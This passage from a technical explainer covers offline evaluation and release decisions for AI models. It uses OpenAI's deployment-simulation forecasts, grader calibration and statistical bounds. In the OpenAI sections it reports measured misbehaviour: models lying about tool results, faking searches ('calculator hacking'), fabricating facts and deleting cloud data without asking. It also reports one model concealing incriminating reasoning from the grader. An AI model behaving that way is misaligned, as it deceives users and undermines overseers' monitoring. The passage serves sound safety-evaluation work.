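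In one of their simulations, the two models were so different that none of the 1,000 rated records in each log had an ordinary weight noticeably above zero. The weighted estimate was therefore practically zero in all 200 simulated logs, although the true value was about 11.45. The estimates didn't vary, so a bootstrap would have given an extremely narrow interval around zero. The embedding method did better, but its average error was still 6.2.

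Xiang and colleagues propose a check on overlap that doesn't need probabilities. For each of the new model's replies, they divide the distance to the nearest rated reply by the distance to the nearest other reply from the new model. A ratio near 1 means that the rated replies cover the same range as the new ones. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, the average ratio was 0.98. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, it was between 5.7 and 5.9, and 94% of the new replies had a ratio above 2.

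The errors followed the same pattern. The estimated share of comparisons that the new model would win was off by 1 to 5 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and by 7 to 10 on RewardBench 2. Doubly robust estimates with weights from a classifier were off by 6 to 13 points across the two datasets. When the team replaced their embedding with simple word counts, the error for GPT-4 under one way of combining the judges rose from 3 points to 11. The support assistant has a margin of one point, so even the smaller of these errors could reverse its release decision.

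This method handles harm even less well, because it assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar texts. An embedding model may represent two replies almost identically even though they recommend different doses of the same medicine and only one is dangerous. If the judges miss the dangerous reply, their correct rating of the safe one won't reveal the mistake.

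## Generating the new model's replies to logged prompts

An evaluator who can run the candidate offline doesn't need importance weights. Instead of searching the log for replies that the new model might have written, the evaluator has the new model write its own. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The evaluator

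1. draws user messages at random from recent conversations, keeping each conversation up to that message and dropping the rest;
2. has the candidate write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to live use;
3. searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and adds any to the list;
4. fixes a grading procedure for each kind, and takes the share of replies it flags as the forecast;
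5. after release, applies the same graders to live conversations and compares the rates.

Unlike replay, this method produces a usable record from every prompt and doesn't require propensities. But no user saw the new reply, so the log contains no response to it. A grader, usually another language model, has to judge the reply instead.

The support company could have its candidate answer all 200,000 logged messages. If any harm were visible in the reply and a grader that catches every case flagged none, the exact upper bound on the harm rate would be 1.5 in 100,000, well below the limit. Replay's 20,000 accepted records gave a bound of 1.5 in 10,000.

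Resolution is harder to grade because it depends on what the customer does next. The accepted records help here because they contain real outcomes of the candidate's own choices. The company could average the grader's predictions over all 200,000 messages and correct that average with the accepted records, as in the doubly robust estimate. If the predictions explained half the variance in outcomes, the standard error would fall from 0.28 to 0.21 points.

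### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding tools, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed this use of their data, so the misbehaviour rates describe only the remaining traffic. A GPT-5 grader checked replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, and most of the others involved deception, such as misrepresenting a tool's results.

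The main test forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from GPT-5.2's conversations. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but improved the simulator and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody looked at the production results until the next day. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the release.

One baseline was OpenAI's existing test on "challenging prompts", which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases, the simulation and this baseline both covered 13 cases in which the live rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%) and the baseline in 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses were ties, because no model had produced extremist content on the challenging prompts.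 Evaluators can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the baseline in 16.

The simulation's predicted rates were also more accurate than those from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

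The other baseline used GPT-5.2's misbehaviour rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation failed to beat it overall (p = 0.66). It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, so common behaviours have the most influence. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 per 100,000 replies, while the old rate was 268 and the new rate was 322. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average. It predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly.

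The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Across all three releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger.

### Mismatched environment and changed traffic

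A forecast can be wrong because the simulator differs from the live system or because users send different prompts after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also running GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment, which gives

live rate / forecast = (live rate / rate on own prompts) × (rate on own prompts / forecast).

The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The second keeps the model and simulator fixed and changes only the prompts. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

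The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used in production. They have since fixed this mismatch.

An evaluator can check for environment error before release by simulating the old model on its own prompts and comparing the simulated rate with the known live rate. Traffic error is harder to anticipate because the new prompts don't exist yet. In the median category, rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models, so the team suggests sampling from the most recent weeks. The models' standing instructions also changed during this period, which makes the comparison of variation within and between models uncertain.

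The simulation did match live use in how rarely GPT-5.2 took a conversation for a test. When asked, the model classified 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. The simulation would therefore rarely trigger good behaviour that depends on recognising a test.

### The interval around the largest miss

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

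The sample of GPT-5.2 conversations had about 200,000 prompts. Williams and colleagues calculated forecasts as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies among N. If they used the whole sample, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three flagged replies. The exact two-sided 95% interval for three in 200,000 is 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the live rate is eight times the upper limit. A bootstrap would also miss the live rate, since its one-sided 95% upper bound is 3.0 per 100,000.

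Sampling error in the live rate can't explain the gap either. About 246 of 700,000 live replies were flagged, which gives an interval of 31 to 40 per 100,000. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the exact size of the simulation. If it had produced 29,000 replies with zero flags, the forecast would have been the same, and the interval would still have ended at 12.5 per 100,000.

Suppose OpenAI had applied the support assistant's harm limit, which is 10 per 100,000, to calculator hacking. The exact one-sided 95% bound is 3.9, so GPT-5.4 would have passed with a live rate 3.5 times the limit. The same calculation for some of the other categories gives these results, all per 100,000 replies:

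| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 live rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 95% upper bound from sampling error | GPT-5.4 live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 15 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 141 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 215 | 206.8 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 21 | 15.9 |

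The live rate exceeded the upper bound in nine of the 20 categories, though only narrowly in one of them. The nominal 95% bounds therefore had coverage of about 55%. Simulating more replies would have lowered coverage further by tightening the bounds around the simulator's rates.

An evaluator could widen the bounds using the errors of past forecasts. Multiplying every GPT-5.4 forecast by 3.6 would have covered the live rate in 19 of the 20 categories, all except calculator hacking. With that multiplier, showing a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 would require a forecast below 1 in 36,000. But this multiplier was chosen after the results were known. A company would have to set its own multiplier from earlier releases and hope that the next simulator error was no larger.

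### Later turns, simulated tools and rare failures

The simulation stops after one reply, so it misses any change in what users write next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. Their comparison of prompts also gives some idea of the problem's size, because GPT-5.4's own conversations include its earlier replies and users' reactions to them. Their effect is therefore part of the traffic error, which was at most a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size is small next to 21, but it could easily reverse a close release decision.

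A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator is trying to predict. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

The model simulating the tools could consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A second model saw a real and a simulated run and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but simulated runs that look real can still differ from real runs in how often a rare misbehaviour occurs.

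The team gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. If it included none, the exact upper bound on the failure rate would be 30 times the true rate. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky prompts and correcting for it afterwards. That would require importance weights again, although the evaluator would at least choose the sampling probabilities.

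New kinds of misbehaviour are harder still, because no grader exists for them yet. The team assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. Since the audit found none in 700,000 live GPT-5.4 replies, they could rule out a new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000. With 200,000 simulated replies, the same calculation could rule out only a new kind more common than 1 in 10,000. The evidence that the audit is sensitive enough comes from one case, calculator hacking, which in retrospect it would have found before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

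### Public conversations in place of private logs

Auditors outside an AI company can't usually see its logs. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat prompts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private prompts. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons.

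Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. WildChat prompts led GPT-5.1 to hack the calculator about as often as it did in live use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the rest, probably because WildChat contains little agentic work.

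An error factor of 11 is too large for a strict harm limit. If a grader flagged none of 100,000 replies, the exact upper bound would be 3 per 100,000. Allowing for the error would raise the bound to 33 per 100,000, more than three times the support assistant's limit.

Comparing models is less demanding. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found any misaligned behaviour in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll warn that the grader, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second grader gave almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

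### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and compared their simulated rates of disallowed content, which cancels errors that affect both models equally. OpenAI forecast about the same rate overall, with a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It tested each change at the 10% level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed by chance.

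OpenAI also checked the simulator by running GPT-5.5 on its own prompts. The median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. The company couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulator too much since then. Such changes make it hard to build the record of past errors needed to widen a bound.

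A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size, which gives the prediction some support.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this result as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety for outside users. It also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the grader relies on. Part of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that had become harder to see.

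### When the grader is wrong

OpenAI's validation can't expose a harm that the grader always misses, because the same grader labels the simulated and the live replies. Let h be the true harm rate, s the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate is then

s·h + f·(1 − h),

and a sampling interval covers this rate, not h. If h is 1 in 10,000, s is one half and f is 1 in 1,000, the grader flags 10.5 replies in 10,000, nearly all of them harmless. People can remove the false alarms by reviewing every flagged reply, but they would still not see the harms that the grader missed.

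Landesberg and Narayan address grader error by calibrating a cheap judge against a smaller set of trusted labels. In their test on chatbot prompts, the cheap judge scored every reply, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. The evaluator fits a function g that converts a judge's score S into the expected trusted label Y. With n replies in all, of which m have trusted labels, the estimate is

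V = (1/n) × sum of g(S) + (1/m) × sum of (Y − g₋(S)).

Here g₋ is the same function fitted without the record in question. The second term corrects the average error of the first. To get an interval, the evaluator resamples whole prompts, refits g each time and recomputes both terms.

| How the nominal 95% interval was computed | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores, no calibration | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating g as exact | 15% to 52% |
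| Calibrated scores, with a jackknife allowance for error in g | 70% to 89% |
| Bootstrap that refits g and includes the correction | 93% to 99% |

With 1,000 prompts and trusted labels for 5% of them, uncertainty in g accounted for about 90% of the variance. Collecting more trusted labels would therefore narrow the interval far more than grading more replies with the cheap judge.

A calibration function fitted on one model's replies may be inaccurate for another's. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking it against 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new candidate. Three models passed this check, but the calibrated judge overrated a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own work by 0.065. The coverage figures exclude the unhelpful model and measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people.

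Rare harms are much harder to calibrate than average quality. If a candidate harms 1 user in 10,000, a random audit of 200 replies has a 2% chance of including a harmful one. An evaluator could add known harmful replies to the labelled set, but this can distort g. In a test on pairs of chatbot replies, changing the share of positive labels from about 51% to 30% made the calibrated estimate 0.14 too low. The older Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates h as (flagged rate − f) / (s − f), stayed almost unbiased, but its intervals were nine times as wide as the calibrated estimate's in a comparison where the shares matched.

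Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies, as many records as replay needed, to show directly that missed harms stay below the limit. Testing the grader on known harmful replies takes less work. If it reliably catches at least half of them, the upper bound from 200,000 unflagged replies doubles from 1.5 to 3 per 100,000, still below the support assistant's limit. This works only if the known cases resemble the candidate's failures, and a new model may fail in ways that nobody has collected examples of.

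## Turning the bounds into a release decision

The candidate's exact bound on resolution, 79.5%, meets its requirement, but its bound on harm, 1.5 in 10,000, doesn't. The company should have written rules for this case before it saw either number, and its next step depends on those rules.

### The procedure in order

The evaluator

1. writes down how to score success and harm, the requirements v* and h*, the accepted error probability, the estimator and bound for each condition, the period the log covers, and the number of candidates and looks allowed;
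2. freezes the candidate and checks the log's contexts, actions and propensities before opening the outcomes;
3. works out the best result the log could possibly give;
4. computes each bound once;
5. chooses among release, staged exposure, more data and rejection.

The analyst makes these choices first because many different choices are defensible. On the support assistant's log, the methods compared earlier gave upper bounds on harm from 0 to 166 in 10,000, so an analyst who picked the method after seeing the bounds could justify either decision. The third step would have shown in advance that this log was too small for the harm limit.

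Rejecting the candidate also requires evidence. The company can conclude that the candidate falls short if an upper bound on its resolution rate is below 79%, or if a lower bound on its harm rate is above 1 in 10,000. On this log, either conclusion would require an estimated resolution rate below about 78.5% or at least six harmful records, respectively.

| Resolution rate | Harm rate | Decision |
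|---|---|---|
| Shown to be above 79% | Shown to be below the limit | Release |
| Shown to be above 79% | Undecided, but the possible harm in a small trial is acceptable | Staged exposure |
| Undecided, or no trial is acceptable | Undecided or below the limit | More data |
| Shown to be below 79% | Any | Rejection |
| Any | Shown to be above the limit | Rejection |

If the checks fail, the company should collect a better log before computing anything, as Steier advises when the data cover the candidate's choices poorly.

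Having two conditions doesn't require a stricter confidence level, because the company releases only if both bounds pass. A candidate that breaks the harm limit can therefore be released only when the harm bound is wrong, which happens in at most 5% of logs.

### Bounding the difference from the live policy

The example treats the live policy's 79% as known. Usually a company has to estimate that figure as well. It could bound the two policies separately and require the candidate's lower bound to exceed the live policy's upper bound, but this ignores what the two estimates have in common. Jeunen and Ustimenko point out that the decision depends only on the difference, whose variance is

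Var(candidate) + Var(live) − 2 × Cov(candidate, live).

When the estimates for both policies come from the same log, they share every matching record in the contexts where the policies agree, so a chance run of easy cases raises both estimates and cancels out in the difference.

Suppose the live policy and the candidate are both deterministic and choose the same strategy in 80% of contexts. From its uniform log, the company estimates a success rate of 79% for the live policy and 80% for the candidate. If it bounds each rate separately, the candidate's lower bound is 79.53% and the live policy's upper bound is 79.47%, so it can show an improvement of only 0.06 points. If it bounds the difference directly, the standard error is about 0.18 points and the lower bound is 0.7 points. The company would need about ten times as many records to show a 0.7-point improvement with separate bounds.

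The gain in precision shrinks as the policies diverge. When the variances are similar, the estimated difference is more precise than the estimate of the candidate's value alone only if the policies agree in more than half of contexts.

Shared data can even make an offline comparison more reliable than a simple live test. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated 10,000 trials with data from a video recommender. Comparing average outcomes between two separate groups of users, one for each policy, picked the worse policy in 27.49% of trials. Weighted estimates of both policies from one policy's log picked the worse one in 9.05%, although each estimate was less precise on its own. With separate groups, chance often lowered the better policy's average while raising the worse one's. The two policies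 were similar and the weights were correct, so this result doesn't show that logs can replace live tests in general.

Jeunen shows in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) that the same idea lets live tests use fewer customers. If the company split its traffic evenly between two policies that agree in 80% of contexts, weighting by the difference in their probabilities would cut the variance by about 80%, so the test would need about a fifth as many customers. This works if the outcome depends on the strategy and not on which policy chose it. A candidate that took longer to reply could annoy customers even where it chose the same strategy, and the weighted comparison would miss that.

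### Choosing among several candidates

A 95% bound allows a 5% risk for one candidate. Suppose the company tests 20 candidates, all with a true resolution rate of exactly 79%, and releases any whose lower bound exceeds 79%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false release is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Estimates from the same log are usually correlated, which tends to lower this figure, but it stays far above 5% unless the candidates are nearly identical.

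Picking only the candidate with the best estimate doesn't solve the problem. With 20 independent estimates, the highest would average about 79.54% by luck alone. Its ordinary lower bound would be about 79.07%, so the typical winner would pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 candidates gets a bound at 99.75% confidence, so the chance of any false release is at most 5%, however the errors are correlated. For a candidate with an estimate of 80%, the lower bound falls from 79.5% to 79.2%, which still passes. The correction affects the harm condition more, because each candidate now needs about 60,000 harm-free accepted records instead of 30,000.

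The count has to include every candidate that anyone evaluated on the log, even those the team abandoned. If nobody kept count, the company can use one part of the log to choose a candidate and an untouched part to certify it. With an even split, the margin below the estimate would be 0.66 points, compared with 0.79 for Bonferroni with 20 candidates, but the company would have less data for choosing the candidate.

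### Repeated looks and gated deployment

An ordinary bound also loses its guarantee if the team keeps collecting data until the result is conclusive, as Waudby-Smith and colleagues warn. If the company checked an ordinary 95% lower bound at ten evenly spaced points, a candidate with a true rate of exactly 79% would pass at least once about 17% of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, it would eventually pass. A confidence sequence keeps its guarantee however often the team checks.

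Karampatziakis and colleagues use one for gated deployment. The live policy keeps running, with some randomness in its choices, while the candidate waits. After each interaction, the evaluator computes

w·r − r,

where r is the outcome and w is the candidate's importance weight. The average of this quantity estimates the candidate's value minus the live policy's. The candidate replaces the live policy as soon as the lower bound on the difference rises above zero, and the team discards it if the upper bound falls below zero. Until then, no customer has dealt with the candidate.

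They tested the gate on images of handwritten digits, with one classifier as the live policy and a better one as the candidate. At 99% confidence, the gate chose the candidate after an average of 657 logged records over five runs. A live test using its own confidence sequence needed 440 records, with each policy serving half. The gate needed more because weighted outcomes vary more, but it would not have exposed any users to the candidate if the candidate had been worse.

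The candidate in that test was better by about 17 percentage points. For the support assistant, with a true gain of one point and 80% agreement between the policies, a similar test on the uniform log would need about 38,000 records on average, even with well-chosen bets. That is only a fifth of the log, so sequential testing could have settled the resolution condition early. The harm condition needs a separate test, which would take much longer to pass.

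### How offline estimates have compared with live tests

Unlike a bound, a comparison with a later live test also picks up wrong propensities, missing context and poor choices of metric.

Of the evidence with usable error rates, the least encouraging comes from the advertising company Criteo. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) compared offline estimates with 39 live tests of product recommenders. They capped the weights at 100 because without a cap the intervals were too wide to support any decision.

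| Estimator | Predicted improvements that the live test confirmed | Real improvements missed | Correlation with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | 28% | 64% | −0.15 |
| Capped and self-normalised | 47% | 33% | 0.24 |
| Capped, normalised separately in each context | 56% | 16% | 0.49 |

The last estimator did best because capping affects some customers more than others. In the paper's example, a tenth of customers are registered and worth far more than the rest, and the new policy improves results only for them. If the cap removes 30% of the weight for that group and none elsewhere, self-normalising estimates the new policy's value at 1.8, when its true value is 2.1. The existing policy scores 1.9, so the company would reject a real improvement.

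Gilotte and colleagues considered missing a real improvement worse than predicting a false one, because Criteo would still run a live test before adopting anything. For a company that released a policy based on logs alone, a false prediction would be the worse error. Even with the best estimator, 44% of the predicted improvements turned out neutral or harmful in the live test.

Newer comparisons look better but are small. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) checked self-normalised estimates of what each row of titles adds to Netflix's homepage against 11 live tests, which removed the rows and measured the loss in engagement. It reports that the estimates explained 82% of the variation in the test results, but with only 11 tests, an approximate 95% interval for that figure runs from 45% to 95%. The estimates could also all be too high by a similar amount and still produce a high figure.

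*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two model-based methods got the direction right in all four live deployment decisions. With only four decisions, that record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, which is about chance.

Accuracy also depends on how directly the policy controls the metric. At Pinterest, replay predicted almost exactly how often a new rule would show shopping content, according to *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026). For clicks, it reliably predicted mainly the direction of change, and for whole-session measures it gave only a trend. The team used replay to choose settings and live tests to make the final decision. Resolution is more like clicks, since it depends on what the customer does after the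 reply.

Simulating users can be much less accurate. *UserArena* (2026) compares several user simulators with one live test of two ranking policies. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the live effect. Five others reproduced between 0.4% and 30%, while two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated the effect.

### Spotify's rule for skipping the live test

A company that has run many live tests can use them to judge how far to trust its offline results. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, develops such a rule at Spotify. For each change to a product, let X be the measured offline effect and τ the true effect on users. The company ships the change without a live test only if

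P(τ ≤ 0 | X) ≤ α,

drops it if P(τ > 0 | X) ≤ α, and runs a live test otherwise.

This guarantee concerns the share of shipped changes that turn out to be bad, which is different from a bound's coverage. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's live tests end with a shipped improvement. Suppose 12 of 100 candidates are real improvements and the other 88 are no better than the live policy. If a valid 95% bound passes 80% of the good candidates and 5% of the rest, the company releases an average of 9.6 good ones and 4.4 useless ones, so about 31% of its releases are mistakes. The share would be lower if the useless candidates were clearly worse than the live policy, since fewer would pass.

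To estimate P(τ ≤ 0 | X), Schultzberg assumes that

- past changes and the next one come from the same population, with the same relation between offline and live effects;
- the true offline and live effects jointly follow a normal distribution;
- measurement errors average zero, have known variances and are independent of each other;
- any model used as a judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions.

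The estimate also has to allow for noise in the past results. In Schultzberg's example, a support agent has a history of 200 changes, and the true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the true live effects (an R² of 0.6). The offline effects have a true variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so only 80% of their observed variance is real. The live effects have a true variance of 0.09, and error adds another 0.09, so the figure is 50%. An analyst who ignored the noise would find

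0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A fairly informative offline test would look nearly useless. Subtracting the known error variances recovers the 60% on average, although the corrected estimate is uncertain. In related simulations with 100 to 400 past changes, bootstrap intervals for R² contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time instead of 95%.

With α at 10%, the rule ships 14% of changes, drops 6% and sends the remaining 80% to a live test. Offline results therefore avoid only a fifth of the live tests, even with a fairly strong relation. The corrected R² was only 0.023 on real data from 183 headline experiments at the website Upworthy, where a model rated how informative each headline was. The rule shipped nothing there because no possible rating was high enough.

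The assumptions are hard to verify, as Schultzberg acknowledges in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, and some violations are dangerous. If a judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good reply in the new version's style, a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. When one change in five came from an unidentified group with a weaker relation, 26% of shipped changes were bad instead of at most 10%. In a company's records, prompt edits and model changes may well be two such groups.

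### Changes after release

The mix of cases can change after release. In the earlier example, half of the cases are easy and half are hard, and the candidate resolves 95% and 65% of them. If the share of hard cases rises to 54%, the candidate's overall resolution rate falls from 80% to 78.8%, below the requirement. If the old policy resolves 94% of easy cases and 64% of hard ones, its rate falls to 77.8%, so the candidate is still one percentage point better. A bound on the difference can therefore remain valid after a change in traffic that invalidates a bound on the rate, as long as the candidate's advantage is similar across types of case.

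Customers also respond to the new policy. If the assistant starts offering refunds after a certain kind of complaint, people may learn to complain that way. A log from the old policy can't contain that reaction, however long the log is.

Releasing without live tests can hide such changes. In Schultzberg's simulation, large offline gains at some point stop helping users and start hurting them. The company keeps releasing the candidates with the best offline scores without live tests, so it has no live results for them. The share of bad releases rises to 31%, against a promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the remaining live tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Also running live tests on a random 40% of the candidates that would otherwise skip them raises detection to 96%.

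The support company can do something similar by keeping a random tenth of customers on the old policy after release. If the assistant handles 5,000 cases a day, a month's comparison would have a standard error of about 0.34 points. With Jeunen's weighting and 80% agreement, it would be about 0.15 points. Making some of the live policy's choices at random would also produce a log for judging the next candidate.

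### The verdict on the support assistant

The candidate meets the resolution requirement, but the log does not establish whether its harm rate is acceptable. The log therefore supports neither a full release nor a rejection. The company can log more interactions under the random policy, or let the candidate serve a small share of customers under close monitoring.

How much more data the company needs depends on whether it wrote down a target at the start. A sensible plan would have set the target at 30,000 accepted records, in which case the company needs 10,000 more. If it sets the target only now, after a clean start, it should count only new records. If it counted the old ones too, it could have chosen a more forgiving target after a bad start, and the overall risk of a false release would exceed 5%.

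| Route | New interactions needed, with no harm | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned target, random logging | 100,000 | 61% | 90% |
| Planned target, limited release | 10,000 | 61% | 90% |
| New target, random logging | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| New target, limited release | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |

A limited release needs a tenth as many interactions as random logging because every interaction uses the candidate's choice. It exposes no more people to those choices than random logging does, and the other nine tenths don't receive a randomly drawn strategy. The company can combine the release's results with the log only if it gives the candidate a random share of all customers and the mix of cases has not changed much.

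The harm bound is useful here even though it failed the requirement. At a rate of 1.5 in 10,000, serving 30,000 customers would harm 4.5 people on average. The company may accept that risk if the harm is a wrongly refused refund, but may not if it is dangerous medical advice. Random logging would carry the same risk. The company could first run the candidate on all 200,000 logged messages, provided that the harm is visible in the reply and the grader catches it reliably.

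*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a common form of limited release, in which the new version gets about 10% of traffic and the system automatically restores the old version if results worsen. Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after monitoring finds a regression (Rydberg, 2026, *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*).

When harms are rare, though, a few days without one are weak evidence of safety. With 10% of the 5,000 daily cases, the candidate would serve 500 customers a day, and even at three times the harm limit it would harm someone only about once a week. The company should therefore run the limited release for the full 20 days under the planned target, or 60 days under a new one, and review every case for harm. It should stop at the first harmful case, since the plan allows none. If 10,000 new cases pass without harm under the planned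 target, the bound falls just below 1 in 10,000 and the company can release the candidate to everyone.
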